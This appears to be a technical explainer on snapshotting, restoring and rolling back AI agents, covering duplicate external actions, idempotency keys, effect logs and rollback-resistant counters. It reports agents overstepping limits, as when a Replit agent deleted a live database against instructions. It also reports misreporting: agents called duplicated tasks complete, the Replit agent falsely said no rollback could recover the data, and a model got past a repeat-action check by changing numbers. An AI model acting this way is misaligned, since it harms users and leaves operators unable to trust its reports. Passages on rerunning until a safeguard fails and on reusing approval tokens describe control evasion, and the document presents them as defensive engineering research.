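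DeltaBox saves the agent after it has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent is not in the middle of writing a file. Linux duplicates the agent's process, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate. Duplication is quick because the two processes share the same memory until one of them changes part of it, and Linux then copies only that part.

DeltaBox handles files in a similar way. The agent sees one ordinary folder, but the folder is a stack of layers, and the agent can write only to the top one. To make a snapshot, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty layer above it. If the agent edited `parser.py` before the snapshot and edits it again afterwards, the second edit goes into the new layer and the saved version remains unchanged below.

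To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches back to the saved layers with a new empty layer on top, and duplicates the frozen process. The new process receives no commands until its files are in place, so the agent cannot start work with memory from one moment and files from another. DeltaBox also uses CRIU to write the changed memory to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen process to free memory.

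The table compares these methods using figures from Dong and colleagues. The ranges are their general estimates. The exact figures are averages from their tests on software-repair tasks, in which they ran E2B and a similar system, CubeSandbox, on their own hardware. E2B runs virtual machines with a program called Firecracker, whose snapshots cover memory but not the disk, so E2B saves the disk separately.

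| Method | Files | Process memory | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Yes | No | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 200 ms to 2 s | 120 to 700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms, or 9.29 ms without the frozen process |

An average task in these tests needed about 26 saves and 28 restores. At the speeds in the table, these would take roughly 40 seconds in total with E2B or CubeSandbox and a third of a second with DeltaBox. Most of that third of a second does not delay the agent, because DeltaBox saves while the model is generating its reply.

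DeltaBox is faster partly because it leaves the virtual machine running and replaces only the agent's process and files. E2B and CubeSandbox also saved only the changes in these tests, but they had to pause and restart a complete virtual machine, and they spent more than half of their restore time waiting for the agent inside to respond.

DeltaBox is fast, but it does not save the virtual machine's operating system or files outside the task's own folder, so an operator who fears that an agent has tampered with the wider system would need a full snapshot. The fastest restore also works only for agents that run as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions. DeltaBox restores more complicated agents from the copy on disk. Frozen processes also use memory. In one test where DeltaBox discarded no snapshots, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots.

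### Starting several runs from one snapshot

An operator who is unsure how to fix a fault can fork the agent and try several repairs at once. Each run gets its own files and memory, so a failed repair does not affect the others. DeltaBox can start 64 runs from one frozen process in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. The runs share all the memory that none of them has changed, so together they need far less than 64 times the memory of a single run.

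Live connections are harder to duplicate. If two copies of a program use the same connection to a model, each may receive part of the other's reply. DeltaBox avoids this by giving the connections to a separate process that it does not fork.

Some information should survive a return to an earlier state. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of failed attempts separate from the restored files and memory, so that the agent does not repeat them. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved states scored 15 times as much as one that could not, though this probably overstates the method's benefit because the game rewards persistence. Restoring a snapshot should not always restore old permissions either. An operator might withdraw an agent's access to a folder at noon and then restore a snapshot from 11 o'clock. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system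 in which the agent would still have no access, because withdrawals override the permissions in a snapshot.

### Why a restored run may take a different course

A restored agent starts from the saved state but may act differently than it did before. Most engines choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. By default, llama.cpp's server uses a temperature of 0.8 and a new random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. If an engine had a 99% chance of repeating each choice, it would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of repeating a whole 500-token answer.

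The operator can save and reuse the seed, or set the temperature to zero so that the engine always chooses the most probable token. Even then, the answers may differ, because computers round numbers and the order of calculations can therefore change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it loses the 0.1 in rounding and gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

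A model's calculations contain many long sums, and a server may add the terms in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a result. When two tokens have almost the same probability, that small change can reverse their ranking. The engine then picks a different token, and everything that follows may differ.

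To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 responses gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that always add in the same order, whatever else the server is doing. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the engine ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. Thinking Machines had done little to speed it up, so others may be able to reduce the slowdown.

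An operator who restores a saved cache may get a different answer from one who rebuilds the cache from the same text, because the order in which the model adds numbers can depend on how much of the context is already cached. Sending a local model one request at a time avoids interference from other users, but it does not prevent this. A different graphics processor or software version can also change the result.

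An agent's results can also vary for reasons outside the model. A website may return a different page, or a test may choose its cases at random. If the operator needs to know exactly what happened last time, a log of the original outputs is more reliable than a new run. AgentRewind restores earlier outputs from its log instead of generating them again.

### Rerunning a failure

A log records only one run of an agent, but an investigator can start many runs from a snapshot made just before a failure. Because reruns differ, the investigator can use them to estimate how likely the failure was, then change one thing and see whether that likelihood changes. An operator who has kept the weights can do this with the same model months later.

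Suppose an agent deleted a customer's folder, and the investigator suspects a badly worded line in its memory file. In 200 reruns from the snapshot, the agent deletes the folder 60 times, or 30%. The investigator then removes the line, changes nothing else and runs the agent another 200 times. It deletes the folder 10 times, or 5%. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the investigator had also switched to a newer model, they could not tell which change had helped.

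Rare failures take more reruns to detect. If an agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance that it won't appear in 200 reruns. Even 300 reruns without a failure show only that the true rate is probably below about 1%.

The reruns have to be isolated, since an agent with working passwords might send real messages or delete more folders. The investigator can disconnect the machine and supply recorded replies in place of live services. If the agent makes a request it didn't make before, there is no recorded reply, and the investigator has to invent a plausible one, which makes the result less certain.

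Missing state can lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion. If the agent deleted the folder after misreading a 15 MB log file, for example, the snapshot wouldn't include the log, because Hermes leaves out files of that size. The agent might then behave perfectly in every rerun, and the investigator might dismiss the original failure as a fluke. Hermes makes snapshots before file changes and destructive commands, so if the agent's mistake was to send an email, the latest snapshot might come from much earlier in the task. An investigator who uses Cline has to restore the files and the task history together, or the agent may start from a situation that never existed.

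To judge whether a set of reruns is a fair test, another investigator would need the weights file, the exact engine version, the token settings, the type of graphics processor, and the agent's context, memory and workspace. Rerunning the unmodified snapshot also helps. If the original failure never recurs in hundreds of runs, either it was rare or the snapshot lacks something that caused it.

An outside investigator has a further problem, because the operator controls all the evidence. An operator facing a claim for damages could edit the memory file so that the agent appears to have ignored a clear instruction. The operator could also run the agent repeatedly from one snapshot and hand over only the log of a run in which it behaved well. That log would be genuine but would not cover the run that caused the damage. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to Agent libOS's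 database can alter its records.

Operators can make later changes to a snapshot detectable by sending its hash to someone else, such as an insurer, as soon as they take the snapshot. But the hash doesn't prove that the snapshot was genuine when it was taken, or that the operator disclosed every run. The developer has no logs to compare with the operator's account, so the investigator has to look for traces outside the operator's machine, such as a bank's record of a payment or an email in the recipient's inbox.

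## What a rollback does not undo

Suppose an operator asks an agent to pay a supplier $500. The agent sends the payment with a random reference number, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request. The bank transfers the money, but the agent crashes before recording this, and the operator's software restores it from a snapshot made just before the payment. The restored agent finds an unpaid invoice and pays it under a new reference number. The bank has no earlier payment with that number, so it transfers another $500. Its records now contain two valid payments, and neither looks suspicious on its own. The example follows one in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the dangers of restoring agents.

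A rollback can return an agent's files and memory to their state an hour earlier, but it does not undo the payments, orders or messages the agent sent during that hour. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, where an output is anything that leaves the saved system.

Ordinary programs can partly solve this problem by recording every random choice and outside reply, then repeating exactly the same steps after a crash. If the program sends a payment again, the request carries the original reference number, so the bank ignores it. Zheng and colleagues point out that existing safeguards depend on this exact repetition. A restored language model writes a new request and may change the reference number or the wording.

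How much an operator can undo depends on what the agent did. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes the agent's context, which the operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which the operator can only partly restore. Reading a web page leaves nothing to undo. An operator can usually reverse a change to a calendar, but not a sent email. Disclosure is even harder to reverse. If an agent uploads a confidential file to the wrong website and then deletes its local copy, a rollback restores only the local copy. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are, does not count the restored file as proof that the disclosure has been undone.

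### Five failures after a restore

Wu and colleagues define five ways an agent can go wrong after a restore, even if the snapshot is undamaged and the software restores it correctly.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs | An agent's notes record that it has checked a settings file, but the restored machine has an older, unchecked file |
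| Inconsistent internal state | The snapshot restores parts that come from different moments | The conversation comes from after a successful test, but the program files come from before the repair that made it succeed |
| Changed outside state | The world has moved on since the snapshot | An agent sends a staff newsletter to a saved list that includes someone who has since left |
| A replay that takes another path | The agent repeats a step and gets a different result | An agent reruns a test that samples cases at random, and this time the sample misses the fault |
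| Forgotten external effects | The agent has no record of something it did outside | An agent creates an access key, loses the record of it and creates another, leaving the first active |

Wu and colleagues measured how often these failures occur, using 347 task traces from two collections of test tasks. TerminalBench supplied 241 traces of command-line work such as programming and system configuration, and AgentBench supplied 106 involving operating-system commands, databases and a simulated household. They ran every task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, with a DeepSeek model choosing the agents' actions. For each task they picked a recovery point at random, restored the agent with the system's own tools and looked for mismatches that could make the task fail or change its result. They repeated the later steps three times to check whether the agent took a different path.

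The table gives the percentage of executions in which each failure occurred at least once, calculated from their counts.

| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent internal state | Changed outside state | Different path | Forgotten external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
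| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The results in the first two columns follow from what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save the project files, while Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation from different moments. E2B's snapshots showed neither problem because each one captures a whole virtual machine at a single instant. However, they did not protect the agent from changes outside the machine, and half of the E2B runs still took a different path.

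The systems make snapshots at different times, so Wu and colleagues warn against using the results to rank them. CrewAI, for example, had no failures caused by changes in outside state because its recovery points came at the start of a task, before the agent had any information about the outside world.

Forgotten external effects were rare mainly because few tasks made lasting changes through an outside service. Most involved local files, databases or simulated environments. The 2.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent that can use a mailbox or a bank account. A manual check also showed that the automated analysis had missed about one in ten of these failures.

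The 67.7% for different paths, by contrast, may overstate the danger. A second attempt may differ from the first and be just as good, and operators often restore an agent so that it will try something else. A different path becomes dangerous when the agent carries over a judgment from the first attempt, such as an approval of a file that it has since rewritten.

Some of the dependence on the outside world comes from ordinary wording. In the saved states, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases whose meaning depends on context, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent saves the instruction "send this month's figures" on 31 March and the operator restores it on 1 April, it refers to a different month. The researchers recommend saving actual dates, names and version numbers instead.

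### How often agents repeat an action

Zheng and colleagues tested the payment problem with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, running inside the coding program Claude Code. Their simulated bank rejected any payment that reused an earlier reference number. The bank processed a duplicate payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without one. They always took the snapshot just before the irreversible action, so the trials show what happens when a restore goes back past a payment, but not how often that happens.

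They also reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. Users had reported repeated tool calls in LangGraph, repeated emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a program for automating office work. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding a session does not reverse external effects.

An agent can repeat an action even when no snapshot is involved. Many agents write a short program that takes several actions in a row. If the third action fails, the agent may rewrite the whole program and run it again, even though the first two actions have already happened. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) searched for such cases in 13,988 recorded runs of AppWorld, a set of simulated shopping, mail and payment applications. They found 1,897 programs that had failed after at least one attempted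 change. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent attempted the same changes again.

Repeating a step is sometimes correct, so Trofimov and Novikov examined a sample of 200 failures in detail. Using the saved databases, they confirmed that 145 had left a task partly done, and they could determine what happened next in 143 of those. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of the 143. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated a harm rate of 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping application, and most came from a few agent configurations, so the rate may not apply to other work.

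Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated something the agent had already done, four destroyed existing data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A duplicate detector can therefore catch only part of the harm. A simple rule that flagged any repeat of a completed type of action caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harm in the sample.

Agents also can't be relied on to report actions they have duplicated. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes in which services timed out, returned errors or received the same request twice. When an agent had caused a duplicate, it reported the task as complete 90% of the time, so the operator may learn of a second payment only from the bank or the supplier.

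### Recording an action before or after taking it

The agent in the opening example paid first and recorded the payment afterwards. Reversing the order creates the opposite problem. If the agent records the payment and crashes before sending it, the restored agent treats the invoice as paid and the supplier gets nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or created and changed online resources. Each time, they caused a failure between the action and the record, then restored the latest snapshot. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first, so changing the order does not make recovery reliable. These figures do not predict how often payments go wrong in normal use, because a crash would rarely fall in that short interval.

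An operator can still choose which error to risk. A duplicate meeting reminder does little harm, so the agent can send the reminder before recording that it has done so. For a large payment, it is usually better to record first, because an unpaid supplier will probably ask for the money, while one paid twice may not mention it.

### Request numbers that stay the same

A better remedy is to give each intended action its own number, called an idempotency key, and use the same key for every retry. The service carries out the first request with a given key, stores the result, and returns that result if the key arrives again. The agent can then repeat a request until it gets an answer without making the same payment twice.

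Li found that checking the account before retrying works when the payment has already gone through and only the bank's reply is missing. In those cases, the strongest models caused duplicate payments in 0.5% of episodes and weaker ones in 18%, a difference that matters to people who run smaller models at home.

Checking whether a request went through fails when the request is still on its way. Suppose the agent sends a payment at noon, receives no reply and finds no payment in the account at 12:01. The request may have been lost, in which case the agent has to send it again. But it may also be waiting in a queue and go through at 12:05, so that sending it again causes a duplicate. The agent can't tell at 12:01 which has happened. Li uses this argument to prove that no method based on checking alone can guarantee exactly one payment, unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit.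 In tests with delayed requests, even the strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes.

If the service does publish such a limit, the agent can wait:

safe time to check = time of request + longest time in transit + delay before completed actions appear

If the limit is 90 seconds and the mailbox search runs 120 seconds behind, the agent has to wait three and a half minutes after each uncertain message. Li says few real services publish a limit. When he let delays vary from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour per episode still prevented fewer duplicates than keys did.

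When Li made every simulated service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every episode that still had duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

An agent is much more likely to change a key after a rollback, because the rollback can erase the old key from its context. Trofimov and Novikov found that agents also change keys when they rewrite a failed program. In a small trial with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, they asked the agent to number its own actions. Harm occurred in 6 of 17 cases without the numbering and in 5 of 17 when their software enforced it, a difference too small to show an effect. In one version of the trial, the software flagged a repeated action three times, and each time the model got past the check by using a new number.

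The agent's software could calculate the key from the content of the request instead. Two requests to pay the same person the same amount would then have the same key, however the model numbered them. Trofimov and Novikov found that content keys would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the software compared requests. But the keys would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again for the next order.

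The safest arrangement is probably for the operator's software to create the key from the purpose of the action, such as "payment of invoice 1042", and save it outside the snapshot before sending any request. The service has to accept keys and store them for as long as the operator might restore an old snapshot. If the bank deletes a key after a day, an operator who restores last week's agent has no protection. Many services, including ordinary email, do not accept keys.

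### Effect logs

If a service does not accept keys, the operator can keep a log of outside actions and check it before each new one. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. The comparison ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and uses those that show the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

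If the agent asks to pay the same supplier the same $500, ACRFence returns the bank's original reply without contacting the bank. If the agent names a different recipient, ACRFence blocks the payment, shows the agent the earlier payment and requires it to start an explicitly separate branch of the task. The design also covers one-time approvals that reappear when a snapshot is restored. Zheng and colleagues did not build ACRFence for the paper, so nobody yet knows how often the second model would allow a duplicate payment or block a legitimate one.

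The log of an agent's external actions, such as payments, has to be stored outside the snapshot, or a rollback would erase it along with the agent's memory. Copies that start from the same snapshot also have to share that log. Otherwise, if an operator forked an agent into four runs with access to the bank, the runs could pay the same supplier four times even if none of them crashed.

A log requires less of the outside service than a key does, but a log alone is not always enough. If the operator's machine loses power after sending a payment and before receiving the reply, the log shows only that the agent tried to pay. Someone then has to check with the bank, which must offer a way to look up past payments. A request still in transit may not appear in the results yet.

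### Compensating actions

A log can prevent a second payment, but it can't reverse the first. To do that, the operator needs a compensating action, a new action that cancels the effect of an old one, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators pair every outside action with its reverse in advance, and require explicit permission for actions that have none, such as sending an email.

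PLANARIAN, the system by Guo and colleagues, does this automatically for databases. It passes the agent's requests to the database, saves the affected rows before each change and records which rows the change adds. All of this happens in one transaction, so either every step takes effect or none does. When the operator goes back to a snapshot, PLANARIAN restores the old rows, deletes the new ones and then restores the local files and programs.

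Undoing an agent's changes has to start with the most recent one. Suppose an agent raised a price from $10 to $12 and later to $15. Undoing the later change first returns the price to $12, and undoing the earlier one then returns it to $10. In the other order, the price would go to $10 and end at $12, which is wrong.

In a test on 50 database tasks, PLANARIAN added 3% to the total time. The prototype can reverse only changes to SQL databases, a common type, and it rejects any database request it cannot make reversible. An operator who needs the agent to send email or pay bills would have to write reverse actions for each service, where reversal is possible.

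Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the same data. Suppose an agent wrongly reduces the recorded stock of a product from 40 to 30, and a colleague then sells 5, which leaves 25. If the operator rolls back the agent and the system restores the old row, the stock returns to 40 instead of the correct 35, because the sale is lost from the count. For a similar reason, PLANARIAN does not let forked copies share the database unless the database can create a separate branch for each copy.

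Even a successful compensating action does not undo every effect of the original. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it is refunded, because the customer had paid twice until the refund arrived. If the second charge emptied the account, another payment might have failed in the meantime.

Delaying the action is simpler where possible. An agent can put messages in an outbox and send them only after it has finished the task and the operator has looked at them. A rollback before that point deletes only unsent messages. This doesn't help if the agent needs a reply to continue, such as when it must book a flight before choosing a hotel.

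### Checks before resuming

Keys, logs and compensating actions concern what the agent did, but an operator also has to check whether the restored plan still makes sense. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that looks for a free time in three people's calendars and sends invitations. The operator then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The operator could easily roll back the search and run it again, but the invitations would still name the old time, which may not appear in the new results.

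Before it restores anything, DART identifies the step that failed and looks for later steps that used its results and have already taken effect. If it finds any, it blocks the partial rollback and starts the whole task again. Yang and colleagues report that the system allowed no unsafe rollbacks in tests across five kinds of task. But starting again does not recall the invitations either, so the operator still has to cancel them, or the three people will each receive two.

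The check uses only the agent's own records, so it needs nothing from outside services. But someone has to define in advance where each step begins and ends, what information it passes on, and which of its effects the agent may reverse. That is practical for a fixed booking procedure, but much less so for an agent that plans its work as it goes. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as an error message, so it would not detect the bad calendar data by itself.

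After a restore, an agent should separately check facts about the outside world. For example, before sending a newsletter from a restored mailing list, it should look up who still works at the company. This requires a service that can provide current information, and Wu and colleagues found no system that automatically repeats all such checks after a restore.

Notes that an operator deliberately keeps through a rollback need similar care. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves lessons from failed attempts but treats some of them as history rather than current fact. If an agent installed a program and noted that it worked, the note may be wrong once the operator rolls back the installation. Yu and colleagues would have the agent verify any observation that depended on an undone action.

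### Recovering deleted data

If an agent deletes a file in the folder its snapshots cover, the operator can restore it. If it deletes data held elsewhere, restoring that data depends on whoever keeps the backups. Agents seldom repair such damage themselves. In the full sample studied by Trofimov and Novikov, the damage remained at the end of the run in 49 of the 51 recoveries that included a harmful action.

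In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which runs on that company's servers. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also wrote that a rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried one and reported that it worked.

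Lemkin could use a recovery system that Replit had built. Someone who runs an agent at home has to set up their own, with backups the agent can't delete. If the agent has full control of the computer and a backup drive stays connected, one bad command could erase both the data and the backups.

Backups also have gaps. If a company copies its database every midnight and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the backup lacks 17 hours of work by everyone who used it, not only the agent. Restoring the database can create the same mismatch as restoring an agent. A shop that took 60 orders that day would have the customers' money but no record in its database of what they bought, and would have to rebuild the orders from payment records and confirmation emails.

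## Limits and logs that the operator can reset

Restoring a snapshot repairs damage, but it also reverts any counter, ban or log that the snapshot contains. Suppose a company sells a local agent with a free trial of 50 tasks and keeps the count in a file on the customer's computer. A customer saves the computer's state on the first day, uses all 50 tasks, restores the saved state and has 50 tasks again. Encrypting the file or hiding copies of it around the disk would not prevent this, because the restore returns every copy to its first-day contents.

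### Why a restored program cannot detect the restore

No cleverer way of hiding the count would save the trial. The proof takes four steps.

1. What a program does next depends only on its code, the data it can read and any new input it receives.
2. A complete restore returns the code and the data to exactly what they were when the operator made the snapshot, say at noon on Monday.
3. Any test for whether something has happened since Monday noon is a calculation on that code and data, so it gives the same answer after the restore as it would have given on Monday.
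4. On Monday the correct answer was no, and after the restore it is yes. A test that gives the same answer both times is wrong once.

Random numbers don't help a program detect that it has been reset. A test that uses them gives each answer with the same probability whether the program is in a state for the first time or has been restored to it, and a freshly drawn random number contains no information about the past.

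New input can help if it comes from somewhere the restore did not reach. For example, the company's server could report that this customer has used 50 tasks, which is exactly the missing fact. A clock is less useful because it can show that two days have passed, but not whether the computer was on during them. The operator of a local machine can also set its clock back. A program could save the latest date it has seen and refuse to run on an earlier one, but the restore would erase that date too.

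*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to crashes. A running program can keep check values in memory to detect whether someone has swapped the data on its disk, but a crash erases them. If someone restores an old copy of the disk before the program restarts, the program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash and continues with the old data.

### Repeated attempts from one snapshot

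Chu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. It reads the number of past attempts from disk, adds one, and blocks the account if the total is more than ten. Otherwise, it saves the new total before checking the guess. Anyone who can restore the disk to its state before the first guess gets ten more guesses each time they do so. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses have a 0.1% chance of success, but 1,000 rounds are enough to try every value.

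The program has to force the new total of attempts onto the disk before it checks the guess. Otherwise, the computer may hold the total in memory for a while, and a well-timed crash can erase it without any tampering with the disk. Protection against rollback doesn't help if the program saves the total too late.

Restores also let an operator repeat a chance event until it turns out as desired. If an outcome has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then

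chance that it happens at least once in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an outcome has a 1% chance per run, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 restored runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 runs it is 95%. A safeguard that stops a forbidden action 99 times in 100 will probably fail at least once against someone who can try 100 times. To keep the risk over those 100 attempts to 1%, the safeguard would have to fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. A hosted service that closed the account after five attempts would keep the risk below 5% without improving the safeguard.

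The formula applies only if the runs can differ. If the snapshot includes the random seed and the engine repeats its calculations exactly, all 100 runs produce the same result. The operator of a local engine can avoid this by choosing a new seed. For a plain chatbot, starting a new conversation works as well as restoring a snapshot, because the model keeps no other memory. A snapshot matters more for an agent that is hours into a task, or for a program that counts failed attempts and locks the user out.

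### Approvals that become valid again

Some companies require a person's consent before an agent does anything drastic. The consent may be a token, a signed code that is supposed to work once. Zheng and colleagues, who studied the duplicated payments described in the previous section, also tested what happens to such a token after a restore.

In one scenario, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete the data of a customer called Alice, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete the data of another customer, Bob. The restored agent still has the approval token but has no record of having used it.

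Whether a used token works again depends on the server that checks it. A server that only verifies the signature will accept the token again, because the signature is still genuine after use. Reuse worked in both trials with such a server. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from how the server checks tokens.

The company's approval records would show only that a manager had agreed to Alice's deletion. Someone would have to compare the approvals with the deletion log to discover what happened to Bob's data. A token that named the customer would have protected Bob, but would not stop an agent from repeating an approved action, such as a refund, on the same account.

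The list of used tokens must also stay out of the snapshot. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 report about Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and keys. A user had used a single-use token to create a backup. After the backup was restored, the token was in the database again, and the user could not revoke it.

### Logs that lose their last pages

A common way to protect a log is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. But if the operator restores a copy of the log from Monday night, all the remaining hashes match, and nothing in the log shows that two days are missing. An auditor could discover this only with a later hash kept by someone other than the operator.

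The same weakness affects model weights. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-STORE*, point out that restoring an old weights file can bring back known flaws, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). The old file still passes its integrity checks because the developer published it. Here the operator may be the victim. Someone who breaks into a hospital's server could replace a repaired model with last month's version without failing the hospital's signature check.

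### How a counter shows which state is the latest

A program has state continuity if, after an interruption, it resumes in the state it had before the interruption and never in an older one. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens also allow the program to stop if it detects tampering with its saved state.

Most research on the subject concerns cloud computing. A customer runs a program on a cloud company's machine and fears that the company, or someone who has broken into it, will feed the program old data. The operator of a local machine controls the disk and the power supply, just as the cloud company does. In the local case, the party that needs protection may be a developer, an employer or a regulator that wants a limit to hold.

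The operator must first be unable to rewrite the program, or they could delete the check. One way to prevent this is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that runs code and holds data that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Before saving its state to the ordinary disk, a program running there encrypts it with a key that stays inside the processor.

Encryption alone does not stop a rollback, because it shows that a program wrote a saved file but not whether the program has since written a newer one. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a protected program that manages an account with a balance of 300. The owner of the machine sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, which leaves nothing. The owner then restarts the program with the first saved file, and the balance is 300 again. The owner can do this without being able to read or change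 the file.

A monotonic counter supplies that fact. It is a number in protected hardware that a program can raise but nobody can lower. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. The files with balances of 300, 200 and 0 would contain the counter values 1, 2 and 3, and the counter would stand at 3. If the owner supplies the first file again, the program rejects it because the file contains 1 and the counter is at 3.

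This protection can lock out an honest operator after a crash. Suppose the program raises the counter to 4 and the power fails before it saves the fourth file. The newest file contains a 3 and the counter stands at 4, so no file will ever match and the program will never start again.

Saving first and updating the protected record afterwards avoids this deadlock, but it can let the operator keep wrong password guesses from being counted. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, considers a design in which the program hands over an encrypted result and updates its protected record only when the operator asks it to commit. The operator cannot read the result, but can see how large it is and how long the program took, which may reveal that a guess was wrong. The operator can then decline to commit, and the guess is not recorded.

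Memoir, a system published in 2011, lets the operator restore a program's previous snapshot after a crash, but only with the request that followed it the first time. It enforces this by keeping, in protected hardware, a short summary of every request the program has received. The program is deterministic, so the same snapshot and request always produce the same answer, and the operator learns nothing new. Someone who guesses 1234, cuts the power and restores the snapshot can only guess 1234 again. Programs that need random numbers keep their seed inside the encrypted snapshot, so the operator cannot rerun a chance event with a new seed.

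A large language model would be hard to protect this way, because small rounding differences can change its answers. The method suits a small program that sits between the user and the model and does a simple job, such as counting attempts or checking approvals.

### From a security chip to an outside service

Parno and colleagues built Memoir on the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip present in many computers. The chip's specification required only 1,280 bytes of lasting memory, which was expected to survive about 100,000 writes. At one write per second, it would wear out in less than 28 hours. Memoir added 76 milliseconds to each request. A second version cut that delay by 17 milliseconds and wrote to the lasting memory only twice each time the computer started, but it needed a backup power supply because a sudden power cut would break it.

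Intel offered counters with SGX, its trusted execution environment. Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state four times a second would wear it out in about three days. Reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the small battery on the computer's main circuit board also deleted all the counters, and both are easy for someone who has the machine on a desk.

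They concluded that a single machine cannot efficiently prevent rollback, and built ROTE to spread the record over a group. When a program saves its state, it sends the new counter value to protected programs on other machines. When it restarts, it asks them for the latest value. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines to cope with f compromised machines and u that do not respond. With one of each, n is 4. An update must reach n − u machines, here three, and a restarting program must hear from three. Any two sets of three among four machines share at least two members, and at most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine reports the latest value. An attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. On a local network, ROTE added 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update.

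The 2017 design in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* instead relies on a server's clients, the people or programs that use it, to keep a shared record of its latest state. Whoever runs the server therefore cannot roll it back unnoticed.

Nimble, a 2023 system, keeps the record in a separate ledger service. Programmers have to change their software to specify which data needs protection. Chu and colleagues designed Rollbaccine to protect unmodified programs, so it works below the file system and copies the disk's contents to other machines. To save time, it copies most data in the background and waits for the copy only when a program requires data to be stored safely at once.

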